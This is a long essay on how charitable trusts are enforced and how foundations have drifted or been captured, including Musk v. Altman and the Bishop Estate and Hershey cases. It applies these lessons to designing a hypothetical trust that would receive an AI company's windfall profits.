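In the 15th century, English courts began to enforce trusts that served the community, and the attorney general brought the cases for the Crown. American states adopted this arrangement. In most states, the attorney general must now be a party to any lawsuit about a charitable trust, according to *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016). Its survey of state offices in 2013 and 2014 found about 355 people, including accountants and support staff, overseeing charities in 48 jurisdictions.

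| Full-time posts for overseeing charities | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

If all 355 gave up their other work to supervise the $488 billion fund in O'Keefe's example, each would oversee about $1.4 billion. But the job would fall mainly to one state's office, and in more than half the jurisdictions that office had fewer than three posts. The lawyers in the Buck case, a dispute about one county, cost more than $12 million.

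Nobody knows how many cases these offices bring. Lott and colleagues asked about powers and methods but did not count lawsuits, and Cindy Lott later told Nonprofit Quarterly that "we don't know the true extent of enforcement". Much of it happens out of public view. Of the offices surveyed, 98% wrote letters to charities, and 79% reported formal litigation such as seeking injunctions. Publicity can drive away a charity's donors, so officials who must also protect its assets have a reason to settle privately. Of the 39 offices interviewed, 62% named dishonest fundraising as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named the enforcement of trusts. A windfall trust would not solicit donations from the public, so its failures would fall under trust enforcement, the less common of the two.

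A funder could pay for better supervision. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* suggests that resources may affect enforcement, though its data do not measure how much each state enforces. A levy of $10 million a year, about 0.002% of the $488 billion, would pay for 50 staff at $200,000 each.

Money would not make an attorney general loyal to a trust's beneficiaries abroad. Voters elect the attorney general in most American states, and people in Malawi have no vote. If the Eight Billion Fund's trustees moved money from poor countries to hospitals in the attorney general's own state, suing them could hurt the attorney general's chances of re-election. Attorneys general do act, but they may do so to protect local interests. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, then running for governor, went to court to stop the Hershey trust from selling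 its chocolate company, a major local employer.

Trustees may also be able to choose which attorney general oversees them. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a state's attorney general has rights over a trust only if its main place of administration is in that state. Unless the trust document forbids it, trustees may move that place to another state or country after giving 60 days' notice, and they need a court's approval only if someone entitled to the notice objects. The attorney general is entitled to it, but an office with less than one full-time post might not read it in time to object. A windfall trust's mandate should require a judge's approval for any move.

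### Co-trustees, named charities and the public

Trustees can sue each other, and they know more than any official about what their board is doing. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let trustees of a medical college bring such a case. The court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it was mainly worried about suits by the general public rather than by trustees, who are few and already have a duty to manage the charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers discussed *Holt* in a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

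Trustees on a self-perpetuating board choose new trustees, so a trustee who went to court would be suing the colleagues who chose her. If retired executives held five of the Eight Billion Fund's nine seats, the other four trustees could still sue. But the five would choose their successors when they retired, and after that there might be no trustee who wanted to sue.

"Special interest" is a vaguer category. The Uniform Trust Code gives a charity some of the rights of a beneficiary, including notice of important decisions, if the trust document requires the trust to pay it, but not if the trustees can choose whether to pay. The Eight Billion Fund could use this rule to give ten charities in ten countries a good claim to sue. Its mandate would promise each of them $1 million a year, at a total cost of $10 million a year. However, a charity hoping for a larger grant next year would have a reason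 to keep quiet.

People with a looser connection to a trust usually fail when they try to enforce its purpose in court. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law textbook, discusses *Russell v. Yale University*, in which a settlor's heir, alumni donors and students sued Yale. They argued that people like them should be able to sue when the attorney general does not act. The trial judge dismissed the case because none of them had standing, the legal right to bring it.

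Members of the public have even less chance of enforcing a trust's purpose in American courts. In England, the Charities Act 2011 allows anyone "interested in" a charity to sue, as well as any two residents of the area that a local charity serves, but they first need permission from the Charity Commission or a judge. A windfall trust could adopt a similar rule. Because it would serve the whole world, any two people could apply to sue, and a judge would reject hopeless claims before the trustees had to hire lawyers.

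### Donors

For most of the 20th century, a donor who gave to an American charity lost the right to enforce the gift's terms unless she had reserved it. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, published in 1959, expressly excluded the settlor (the person who created the trust) and the settlor's heirs from those who could sue to enforce a charitable trust. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code reversed the rule in 2000 by allowing the settlor, "among others", to sue. Thirty states had adopted the code by the time of Lott's report. The Restatement's third edition also gave settlors this right in 2012.

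California courts were already moving towards letting donors enforce the terms of their gifts. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The gift would move to another University of California medical school if UCLA failed to meet its conditions. UCLA accepted the money, but the donor claimed that it had not appointed anyone suitably qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed and let the donor sue.

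A donor who cares about a gift is a good enforcer because she remembers what it was for and may be able to afford lawyers. The largest test of donor enforcement so far involves the company whose foundation now resembles a windfall trust.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, and that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had broken both.

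Musk also asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's plan to restructure. She refused in March 2025 because whether a charitable trust existed was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she also said the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk if the gifts had created a trust.

Two months later she dismissed several of Musk's claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). She held that his emails with the other founders did not amount to an express contract, and that he and Shivon Zilis, another former director, could not sue on OpenAI's behalf. Musk had left years before, so his right to sue had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets. Directors who resign in protest may therefore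 lose their best legal means of challenging the organization.

The charitable-trust claim survived, and OpenAI challenged it again before trial, arguing that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust and that the money had not come directly from Musk anyway. Most of it had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such an account gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the firm on which charity should receive it.

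In January 2026 the judge rejected both arguments. She held that California's courts follow the newer Restatement, that Musk had standing as the settlor, and that he also had a special interest. Giving through an intermediary did not remove his standing, because the firms had made the donations on his advice. To hold otherwise, she wrote, would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Other courts need not follow this trial judge's reading of Californian law, but it is a problem for the idea of putting a sincere charity between an AI company and the trust. If the company told the charity where to send the money, a judge might let the company sue as if it had given the money directly.

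The judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI left the jury to decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. Under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. A company that gives shares to an existing nonprofit without a written mandate might face the same argument decades later, but a windfall trust with one would avoid it.

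By April 2026 Musk had cut the case from 26 claims to two. He wanted OpenAI's charitable arm to receive as much as $134 billion, and Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts, according to Fortune (2026). The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

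Musk had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach, so his claim was too late if that was before August 2021. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and he did not grasp the full extent until 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him draft terms for the new company in August 2018. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Nobody has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested he would struggle because when he should have known is a question of fact, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

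A time limit of this kind is especially dangerous when a fund drifts gradually. Suppose the poorest countries' share of the Eight Billion Fund falls steadily from 70% in 2035 to 15% in 2070. In 2040 it would be about 62%, a drop hardly large enough to justify a lawsuit. By 2070 the case would look overwhelming, but the trustees could argue that anyone who read the accounts in 2040 should have sued by 2043. A court might treat each year's budget as a new breach, and the mandate should say so explicitly. It should also require the trustees to publish the poorest countries' share every year, so that potential plaintiffs can see the trend early.

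Musk named California's attorney general as an involuntary defendant, but the attorney general asked the court to drop the claim against him. The attorneys general of California and Delaware instead negotiated their own agreement with OpenAI in 2025.

### Private enforcers

When officials are too busy to watch the trustees and donors have their own aims, a trust can appoint someone to do it. The Cayman Islands require this for STAR trusts, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) law of 1997. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, and can last forever. The people it benefits cannot, as beneficiaries, sue to enforce the trust. Only an enforcer can, so every STAR trust must have one, and the court can fill the post if it falls vacant. The enforcer can also see the records that a beneficiary of an ordinary trust could see.

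Depending on the trust document, a trust protector might be able to dismiss trustees, veto payments or approve changes to the terms without a lawsuit. The adviser in a directed trust is poorly suited to overseeing it, because someone then has to oversee the adviser.

An enforcer's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. If the trustees hold these powers, an enforcer who criticises them risks dismissal, while a funder could use them to interfere in the trust permanently. A better arrangement might let several outside bodies, such as a court and a few universities in different countries, each appoint one enforcer for a single long term. Only a judge could remove an enforcer, and only for misconduct. The mandate could fix the enforcers' budget at 0.01% of the fund each year. For a $488 billion fund, that is about $49 million, enough to fight several cases like Buck at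 once.

A captured enforcer could do more damage than a lazy one, because Delaware's 2025 act lets the trustees and the funder rewrite some trusts if the enforcers consent. The fund should therefore have several enforcers, any one of whom can sue, and require all of them to agree to any change in the terms. If there are three, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being under the company's influence in 2060, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 27%, but the chance that all three are is one in a thousand. A company able to win over one enforcer might well use the same methods on the others, which would make the chance that all three are compromised much higher.

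### Harassing lawsuits and hostile funders

Letting more people sue also makes it easier to sue for bad reasons. The trust pays its lawyers out of money meant for the beneficiaries, and trustees who expect a lawsuit over every decision may make only safe grants. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the case brought by Musk, who owns a competing AI company, part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment".

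A self-interested plaintiff can still be useful. Musk asked for the damages to go to the charity, and his lawsuit revealed internal emails and private notes that the public would probably never have seen otherwise. For a windfall trust, the danger that nobody sues is surely greater than the danger of harassing lawsuits. Harassment is also easier to control, through a permission stage like England's or a rule that the loser of a frivolous case pays the costs.

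Those filters may not be enough when the plaintiff is a funder who dislikes the trust's purpose. For example, the Eight Billion Fund's trustees might sue the company in 2045 for $30 billion in missed payments. The company, as settlor, could then sue them under section 405(c) for neglecting the retraining rule. If a judge let that suit proceed, the trustees would face years of litigation in two cases, and they might offer to settle their claim for $10 billion.

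The company could also use a settlement to change what the mandate means. The Uniform Trust Code lets interested people resolve many disputes without a judge, including disputes over interpretation, as long as the settlement does not violate a "material purpose" of the trust. The company and the trustees might agree, for example, that "retraining" means courses in the company's products. The company would also have no reason to complain if the trustees overpaid for its data centres, even though it would know about the overpayment.

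Letting funders sue is much more attractive if several rival companies pay into the same fund. If the trustees overpaid one company for its data centres, its rivals would have the motive and the money to object. The mandate could allow a funder to sue only over the trustees' dealings with another funder. The Uniform Trust Code lets a trust's terms override most of its rules, so a drafter could probably restrict section 405(c) in this way. Any settlement of such a suit should require the consent of the independent enforcers and court approval.

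That restriction would disadvantage a founder who sincerely wants the fund to help everyone, but the mandate could give her a right to sue in her own name, separate from the company's. Her right would end when she died, whereas whoever ran the company next could use a right that belonged to it.

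## Foundations that drifted or were captured by their trustees

Trustees have often departed from a trust's purpose for years before anyone sues. Histories of individual foundations cover those years, including how the trustees got their seats, how much they earned and which decision changed the purpose. Critics accuse the trustees of the Ford Foundation, the Barnes Foundation and Princeton's Robertson Foundation of drift. Trustees captured Hawaii's Bishop Estate and, in a different way, the Hershey Trust. Girard College's trustees obeyed the founder for more than a century until a court stopped them, and most people are now glad it did.

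### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company and son of its founder, created the Ford Foundation in January 1936 with a block of company stock. It existed for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", according to Automotive History's *HFII resigns as Ford Foundation chairman*. Cutlip, a historian of public relations, cites a suggestion that a 1935 law raising inheritance taxes had a lot to do with the foundation's creation. The Ford stock that Edsel left to the foundation carried no votes, so the family could give away much of the company's value and keep control.

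Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, joined the board at the start and became president when his father died in 1943. He appointed the committee behind the Gaither Report of 1949, which became the authoritative statement of the foundation's mission, and he recruited trustees from outside the family. In a 1973 interview he still praised the report but called himself stupid for giving up control. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he said, as quoted in Fleishman (2018), *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*. He resigned in December 1976. According to the Capital Research Center, he was the last family member on the 14-person board.

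Ford wrote in his resignation letter that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism", but that he could find little recognition of this in anything it did. Newspapers focused on that line, but Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that he had several other grievances, including that the foundation was tackling as many problems as it had 10 or 15 years earlier on half the income. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the staff discussed the letter widely but changed little because of it. Many of them thought he should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly.

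Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the foundation cannot have departed from its donors' intent because the donors never stated a concrete one. He seems to be right about the wording. A grant to a university full of critics of capitalism may well serve "the public welfare", and neither Ford nor a judge could have pointed to a clause that forbade it. But a mandate to "improve the lives of all people" is almost as open. If the retired executives on the Eight Billion Fund's board wanted to pay for research at their old company, they could make Fleishman's argument too.

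From a windfall trust's point of view, Ford's complaint is also mildly encouraging. A company's heir ran the foundation, brought in outsiders and then found he could no longer control it, but the money stayed in the foundation. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, publicly thanked him for broadening the board. If an AI company does not share its trust's purpose, the trust needs the company to lose control in this way. But once the Ford family had gone, nobody outside the board could hold the trustees accountable. The family and the foundation have since reconciled, and Fortune (2024) published a joint piece celebrating their "extraordinary rapprochement".

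### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia chemist and businessman, wrote down his wishes in far more detail than the Fords did. He set up his foundation in 1922 "to promote the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". Its gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb five miles from the city centre, held about 180 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 59 Matisses, which he arranged on the walls himself. He limited the number of visitors and banned loans and reproductions. Barnes apparently distrusted the city's art establishment, so he gave control to a board of five that Lincoln University would eventually choose, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage*.

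Barnes died in 1951, and in the 1990s a judge let 83 of the paintings go on a world tour. In 2002 the trustees said they were running out of money and asked the local court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five to 15. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

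In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott told the trustees to value the art they kept off display, since selling it might depart less from Barnes's wishes than moving the gallery. Museums regard selling art to pay the bills as unethical, but Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* quotes Ott as writing that such problems "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes". By December he had concluded that sales would probably not be enough, and he allowed the move. The new gallery had to copy Barnes's arrangement of the pictures, but in 2023 the court let the foundation lend works and move them around the building for exhibitions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023) explains.

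The case went ahead as one of deviation, a change of method only, and a defender of the ruling wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the mission was never at issue. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010), the trusts lawyer Robert Louis called Barnes "a bizarre character" who had imposed unworkable conditions. Opponents thought the setting was central to the foundation's purpose. A friends' group, some of the foundation's students and the county government tried to reopen the case, and the county had a plan to keep the gallery solvent where it was. Ott refused to hear them because they lacked standing, and the Broad Street Review bitterly attacked his decision. In 2012 he ordered the losers to pay $40,000 in costs, Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported.

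Barnes's rules were clear, but they limited the gallery's income, and the endowment could not cover the shortfall. The trustees needed new donors, who had their own views on where to display the paintings. Far more people can now see the paintings, so perhaps little harm came of it. An AI company could follow the same steps with worse intentions. Suppose a crash wipes out most of the Eight Billion Fund in 2050, and the company offers $50 billion if the board grows from nine seats to 27. The 18 new trustees would have a two-thirds majority, the same share as the new seats at the Barnes. A judge might well approve if the fund would otherwise go broke. The mandate should fix the size of the board and forbid trustees to accept money with conditions about seats or purposes.

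### Robertson v. Princeton

In 1961 Marie Robertson gave $35 million to train graduate students at Princeton for public service. The money went into a separate Robertson Foundation, and the university appointed four of its seven trustees. Her family sued in 2002, claiming that Princeton had spent the money on other things and sent too few graduates into government. They also objected when the board hired Princeton's own investment company to manage the fund from 2004, although the fund then grew from $561 million to more than $900 million by June 2008, according to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008).

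The two sides settled in December 2008, about six weeks before the trial. They dissolved the foundation and moved its assets into a Princeton endowment with the same purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton" (Princeton University, *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds*, 2008). The Robertsons lost their board seats but got $50 million plus interest for a new foundation to prepare students for government, and $40 million for legal costs. Both sums were to come from the assets built up from Marie Robertson's gift (The NonProfit Times, *Princeton, Foundation Settle Donor Intent Case*).

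Princeton's legal costs were also above $40 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*. Together the two sides spent more than twice the original gift, before allowing for inflation, and the case never established whether Princeton had broken the gift's terms. The family paid its lawyers from the Banbury Fund, a charity that Charles Robertson set up in the 1940s for other causes. The fund shrank from about $50 million to under $10 million during the case. A writer in The Chronicle of Philanthropy concluded that the Robertsons, not Princeton, were trying to overturn the gift.

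The main weakness was that the university both spent the money and held a majority on the board that judged how well it was spent. The gift set no target that an outsider could check. It could have required, for example, that half of the graduates be working in government five years later, as counted by an independent firm. An annual survey would have cost very little compared with the $80 million spent on lawyers. The same approach would suit the Eight Billion Fund, because "at least 60% of spending goes to the poorest countries" is much easier to litigate than "impartially".

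### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last descendant of King Kamehameha the Great, died in 1884. She left about a tenth of the Hawaiian kingdom's land in trust "to erect and maintain in the Hawaiian Islands two schools", one for boys and one for girls. Her will provided for five trustees, and when one left, the justices of the Supreme Court were to choose a replacement. This rule was sensible at the time because the court already supervised trusts and members of her extended family chose the justices, according to *Renewed Trust* (Brandt, King and colleagues, 1999).

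Hawaii then became a republic, an American territory and a state, and the justices of each new Supreme Court kept choosing the trustees, acting as private individuals. By the 1990s the trust was worth roughly $10 billion and each trustee earned about $900,000 a year. The princess had not mentioned pay, and a state formula allowed that amount. Four of the five trustees had strong political connections. One had been Speaker of the state House, another had been president of the Senate, a third had just chaired the commission that shortlisted judges, and a fourth had chaired the governor's re-election committee on Maui.

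*Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998) describes how the holders of these posts helped to appoint one another. The Speaker and the Senate president helped to choose the members of the judicial commission. The commission drew up lists of candidates for the Supreme Court, the governor appointed justices from the lists, and the justices appointed politicians as trustees. Failed candidates for the court recalled commission members asking them whom they might pick as a trustee. In 1994 the justices, wanting political cover, asked a panel of community leaders to suggest trustees. The panel's list did not include the governor, John Waihee. *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997) reports that the justices stared at the list until one asked, "Where's his name?" They then ignored the list and appointed a friend of Waihee's.

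The trustees put more than $2 million of their own money into a Texas gas venture in which the trust invested $85 million. The trust's lawyer there hoped to recover $20 million at most. One trustee, Henry Peters, was among the buyers of a golf course from the trust and negotiated the purchase for them. The will required the trustees to spend the trust's income every year, but they quietly reclassified about $350 million of it as capital. The trust had never spent more than about $70 million a year on charity, or 0.7% of its value, while ten children applied for every school place. The trustees also spent about $1 million lobbying against a federal law that would let tax officials recover excessive pay from charity managers.

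Several people were supposed to oversee the trustees. A court-appointed "master" reviewed the accounts every year, but the trustees ignored the recommendations, and one former master said they could "simply outlast any master". The attorney general could sue, but no attorney general had ever tried to remove a trustee. An appeal would have gone to the justices who had picked the trustees.

In 1997 students, parents and alumni of the school marched against the trustees' overbearing management. That August, King and colleagues (a federal judge, a priest, a retired state judge, a former principal and a law professor) published their essay. One Honolulu newspaper had delayed printing it for weeks, and its rival ran it the day after receiving it. Three days later the governor, by then Ben Cayetano, called for an investigation. Four of the five justices soon gave up choosing trustees, and a new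 court master, Colbert Matsumoto, wrote damning reports. The trustees still stayed for well over a year. They paid lawyers from the trust to fight the inquiry, and a court report on the bills found that they had "thought of the assets as their own", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Brandt and colleagues note a widespread belief that the attorney general, Margery Bronster, lost her job because of the case.

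The federal tax authority forced the trustees out by threatening in April 1999 to end the trust's tax exemption unless all five left. It called this condition "nonnegotiable", as Judge Kevin Chang recorded in his *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report* (1999). Brandt and colleagues put the cost of losing the exemption at $750 million. On 7 May Chang removed four trustees and accepted the temporary resignation of the fifth, Oswald Stender. Stender had joined the board only because the justices had deadlocked over other candidates, and he had since tried to reform it. All five had left permanently by the end of the year. The trust paid $9 million in back taxes, against the $65 million that officials had first demanded, according to Daysog (1999), in *Judge OKs Bishop-IRS settlement for $9 million*.

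The appointment rule failed because the princess had named an office and could not control what sort of people would hold it a century later. High pay made the problem much worse by making each seat worth bargaining over. At the same ratio of pay to assets, nine trustees of a $488 billion fund would earn about $24 million each, so a windfall trust should set pay as a fixed sum, never as a share of the fund. The trustees' fall is also a warning about Delaware purpose trusts. The tax authority had power over the Bishop Estate because it could threaten the estate's charitable tax exemption, which a non-charitable trust does not have.

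### How the Bishop Estate recovered

Since January 2000 a probate judge has chosen the trustees. A screening committee of at least seven people, whom the judge appoints, advertises the post, interviews applicants and names three finalists. The public can comment before the judge picks one. Trustees serve five years and may serve five more. Hawaiʻi First Circuit Court's *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025) records that the court had used this process eleven times, and that the trustees and the attorney general agreed everyone had followed the rules. The trust was worth about $11.2 billion in 2023.

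In the same order, the judge resisted small steps back towards the old system. She refused the trustees' request for terms of up to 15 years. She also barred sitting trustees and the chief executive from the screening committee, because the will had never let trustees choose their successors.

Before ruling, she had asked three lawyers to review the process. Their *Special Masters' Report on the Trustees' Petition for Review of Trustee Selection* (Matsubara, Sonnenberg and Gusman Wong, 2024) found that it was "not broken". Matsubara had designed the process in 1999, so the review was not wholly independent, and some alumni and community members complain that the process is still too closed (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). But 25 years without another scandal is good evidence that a fund can recover from capture. Hawaii also kept a permanent unit to oversee charities (Hawaii Department of the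 Attorney General, *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight*, 2017).

### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, signed a trust deed in 1909 to support a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust was worth $5.9 billion, with about 58% of that in shares of his chocolate company. It held 31% of the company's stock and 77% of the votes. On 25 July the trustees announced that they were looking for a buyer for the company because they wanted to spread the school's money over more investments, as trustees normally should. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion.

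Former pupils and residents of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company, were furious. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, argued in court that a sale could do "irreparable harm" to the town. PLANSPONSOR's *Hershey Deal Melts Away* reports that Wrigley had agreed to keep the local factories open and to call itself Wrigley Hershey. Judge Warren Morgan temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees abandoned it.

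In October Morgan criticised the board and ordered it to notify the attorney general promptly if it ever planned to sell control again, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. The trustees had already promised not to sell without the court's approval. In 2016 the company still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments (Fortune, 2016).

The school was the trust's only beneficiary, but Fisher spoke mostly for the town. In effect, local voters gained a veto over a fund that belonged to poor children, and this did not require any trustee to be corrupt.

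Fisher's position had some merit. Many of the school's former pupils supported him, and the trust had about $4.5 million for each of its 1,300 pupils, so the school would probably have survived a bad year in the chocolate business. The trustees were also not obviously wiser guardians. In 2016 the trust dismissed its executive vice president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a compliance officer whose leaked letter described the board's feuds. Still, the children's interests should have decided the question, and the trustees' lawyers were the only people in court whose sole job was to argue for those interests.

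A windfall trust that held a tenth of an AI company could face the same problem. If the Eight Billion Fund decided in 2045 that the shares were too risky, the state where the company employed 50,000 people would have a strong incentive to block the sale. The mandate could avoid this conflict by requiring the trustees to sell a fixed fraction of the shares every year from the start, so that no single sale would be large enough to fight over.

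### Girard College, and when obedience is wrong

Stephen Girard, a sea captain and banker who died in 1831, left a fund to the city of Philadelphia for a school that would take "as many poor white male orphans" as its income could support. The school opened in 1848, and for more than a century its trustees did what he had asked. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board was an agency of the state, so it could not lawfully turn Black boys away because of their race. In response, Pennsylvania's courts replaced the city's board with private trustees, who still admitted only white boys. The first Black pupils entered in 1968, after eleven more years of lawsuits and protests outside the school's wall, according to the National Archives.

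The usual safeguards were all intact. Girard's wording was clear, his trustees were loyal, and the state's judges went to some trouble to enforce the will. As a result, the school rejected poor orphans because they were Black. The remedy came from constitutional law and street protests rather than from the trust itself.

The change can be defended as faithful to Girard's broader purpose, but almost any drift can be justified by keeping a founder's general aim and discarding the inconvenient details. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown* (1968), the federal appeals judge Gerald McLaughlin quoted the will's opening thoughts about "the importance of educating the poor", and a school open to all poor boys arguably served that aim better. The same defence would work just as well for moving the Barnes, and the San Francisco Foundation tried something like it with the Buck Trust.

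It is more useful to ask who is harmed when trustees obey a donor. Barnes's rules made some paintings hard to see, while Girard's rule denied children an education because of their race, and they had no say in it. Obeying the donor is wrong when it does serious injustice to people who were not part of the agreement, which is much harder to show than that the money could do more good elsewhere.

The Girard change also let more people in. A windfall trust could make it easier to add recipients than to remove them, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote of the trustees to add a group but a unanimous vote and a judge's approval to remove one. The retired executives would then find it very hard to drop "impartially".

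But widening eligibility is not always an improvement. The Bishop Estate's schools, for example, give preference to Native Hawaiians. The princess's will mentions that preference only in a passage about supporting orphans and the poor, but her husband wrote in 1901 that she had meant it to apply to the schools, and the trustees used their power over admissions to adopt it. When she wrote her will in 1883, the native population had fallen from an estimated 300,000 or more to about 44,000.

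A conservative nonprofit is challenging Kamehameha Schools' admission policy in federal court, and dozens of the schools' supporters gathered at the courthouse for a hearing in November (Ordonio, 2026, *Kamehameha Schools fights to protect its admission policy in court*). In early December, the judge questioned whether the two teenagers who are suing had been "denied an equal opportunity to compete" (Lovell, 2026, *Judge Questions Discrimination Claims In Kamehameha Admissions Lawsuit*). Opening the schools equally to everyone would help some children but take places from the descendants of the people the princess was trying to save.

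Every new recipient of a fixed sum leaves less for the others. If the Equal Share Trust could admit digital copies of people by a two-thirds vote, anyone who could afford to make a million copies of himself might collect a million shares. So this easier route should probably be open only to people whom the trust excludes for a reason its mandate rejects. Citizens of a hostile country would qualify if a clause barred them, because an impartial mandate gives no weight to nationality. Digital copies would have to take the harder route.

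### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these foundations because something went wrong or someone went to court. If 1% of a country's 100,000 foundations betrayed their purpose in a generation, writers would have 1,000 scandals to choose from, and a reader who studied only the worst 50 could not tell whether the rate was 1% or 40%.

Much of the literature on donor intent comes from American conservatives, including Philanthropy Roundtable and the Capital Research Center, who worry that rich people's money will drift to the left after they die. Jane Takes On History's *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (2024) treats the Ford Foundation as reason enough not to start one, because it had "essentially" gone rogue. John Olin, a conservative industrialist, drew a similar lesson from Henry Ford II's resignation from the foundation's board and told his own trustees to spend everything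 within their working lives.

Fleishman thinks this tradition has searched for bogeymen to frighten donors. He is an advocate too, and wants donors to keep founding perpetual institutions. He writes that many of America's largest and most admired foundations have not strayed from their donors' intent, but he doesn't name or count them in that article.

The evidence is much stronger in some of these cases than in others. Campaigners wrote *Broken Trust*, but a court master, a probate judge and the federal tax authority later supported its main charges using the trust's own records. Nobody made comparable findings about Ford or Princeton, where the dispute is largely about what the founding words meant. The Hershey record shows clearly who did what, but not whether the school would have been better off with Wrigley's money.

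Trusts that quietly succeed leave little record. The Bishop Estate's recovery is documented in a docket so long that the court itself called searching it "cumbersome". Girard College still teaches children from poor families nearly two centuries after its founder's death, but it appears in this literature mainly because of its former whites-only admission rule.

Quiet failures are just as hard to find. The Eight Billion Fund's trustees could let its money drift towards their local hospitals without bribing a politician or asking a judge to move an art collection. No heir would resign in protest, and there might never be a lawsuit for historians to study.

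## Funds paid for by parties opposed to their purpose

Stephen Girard and Beryl Buck wanted their money spent as they directed, but a company that pays into a windfall trust to satisfy a regulator may not care where the money goes, or may even be hurt by how it is used. Four cases are closer to that company's situation. Cigarette makers paid for two foundations whose purpose was to reduce smoking, an asbestos company paid its victims largely in its own shares, and the consumer-goods group Unilever agreed to leave an activist board in place at an ice-cream company it was buying.

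### The American Legacy Foundation

In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by the attorneys general of 46 states. The settlement required them to pay the states $4.5 billion in 2000, rising to $9 billion a year from 2018 "in perpetuity", before adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). The companies also agreed to pay for a new national foundation to cut smoking among young people. It opened as the American Legacy Foundation and has been called Truth Initiative since 2015.

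The foundation got much worse terms than the states did. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the companies owed it $25 million a year for nine years, plus $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years for public education. That comes to $1.675 billion, less than a fifth of what the companies would owe the states in 2018 alone.

After 2003, the $300 million a year would continue only if the companies in the settlement still held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. They held more than 99% when they signed, but they raised prices to pay for the settlement, and smaller firms outside it undercut them. Their share fell below the threshold, and the large payments stopped. Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reports that only the smaller base payments continued, until 2008. If the $300 million a year had continued, the foundation would have received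 another $6.9 billion by 2026.

This could happen without anyone breaking a promise. The states had a similar but much gentler clause in their part of the deal. If the companies' market share fell by seven percentage points, the first two points had no effect on the states' payments, and the other five could cut them by 15%. The same fall cost the foundation its entire payment. The foundation's clause also gave a health charity a financial interest in the largest cigarette makers beating their rivals. A windfall trust should prefer the states' version, and the sliding schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed is closer to it.

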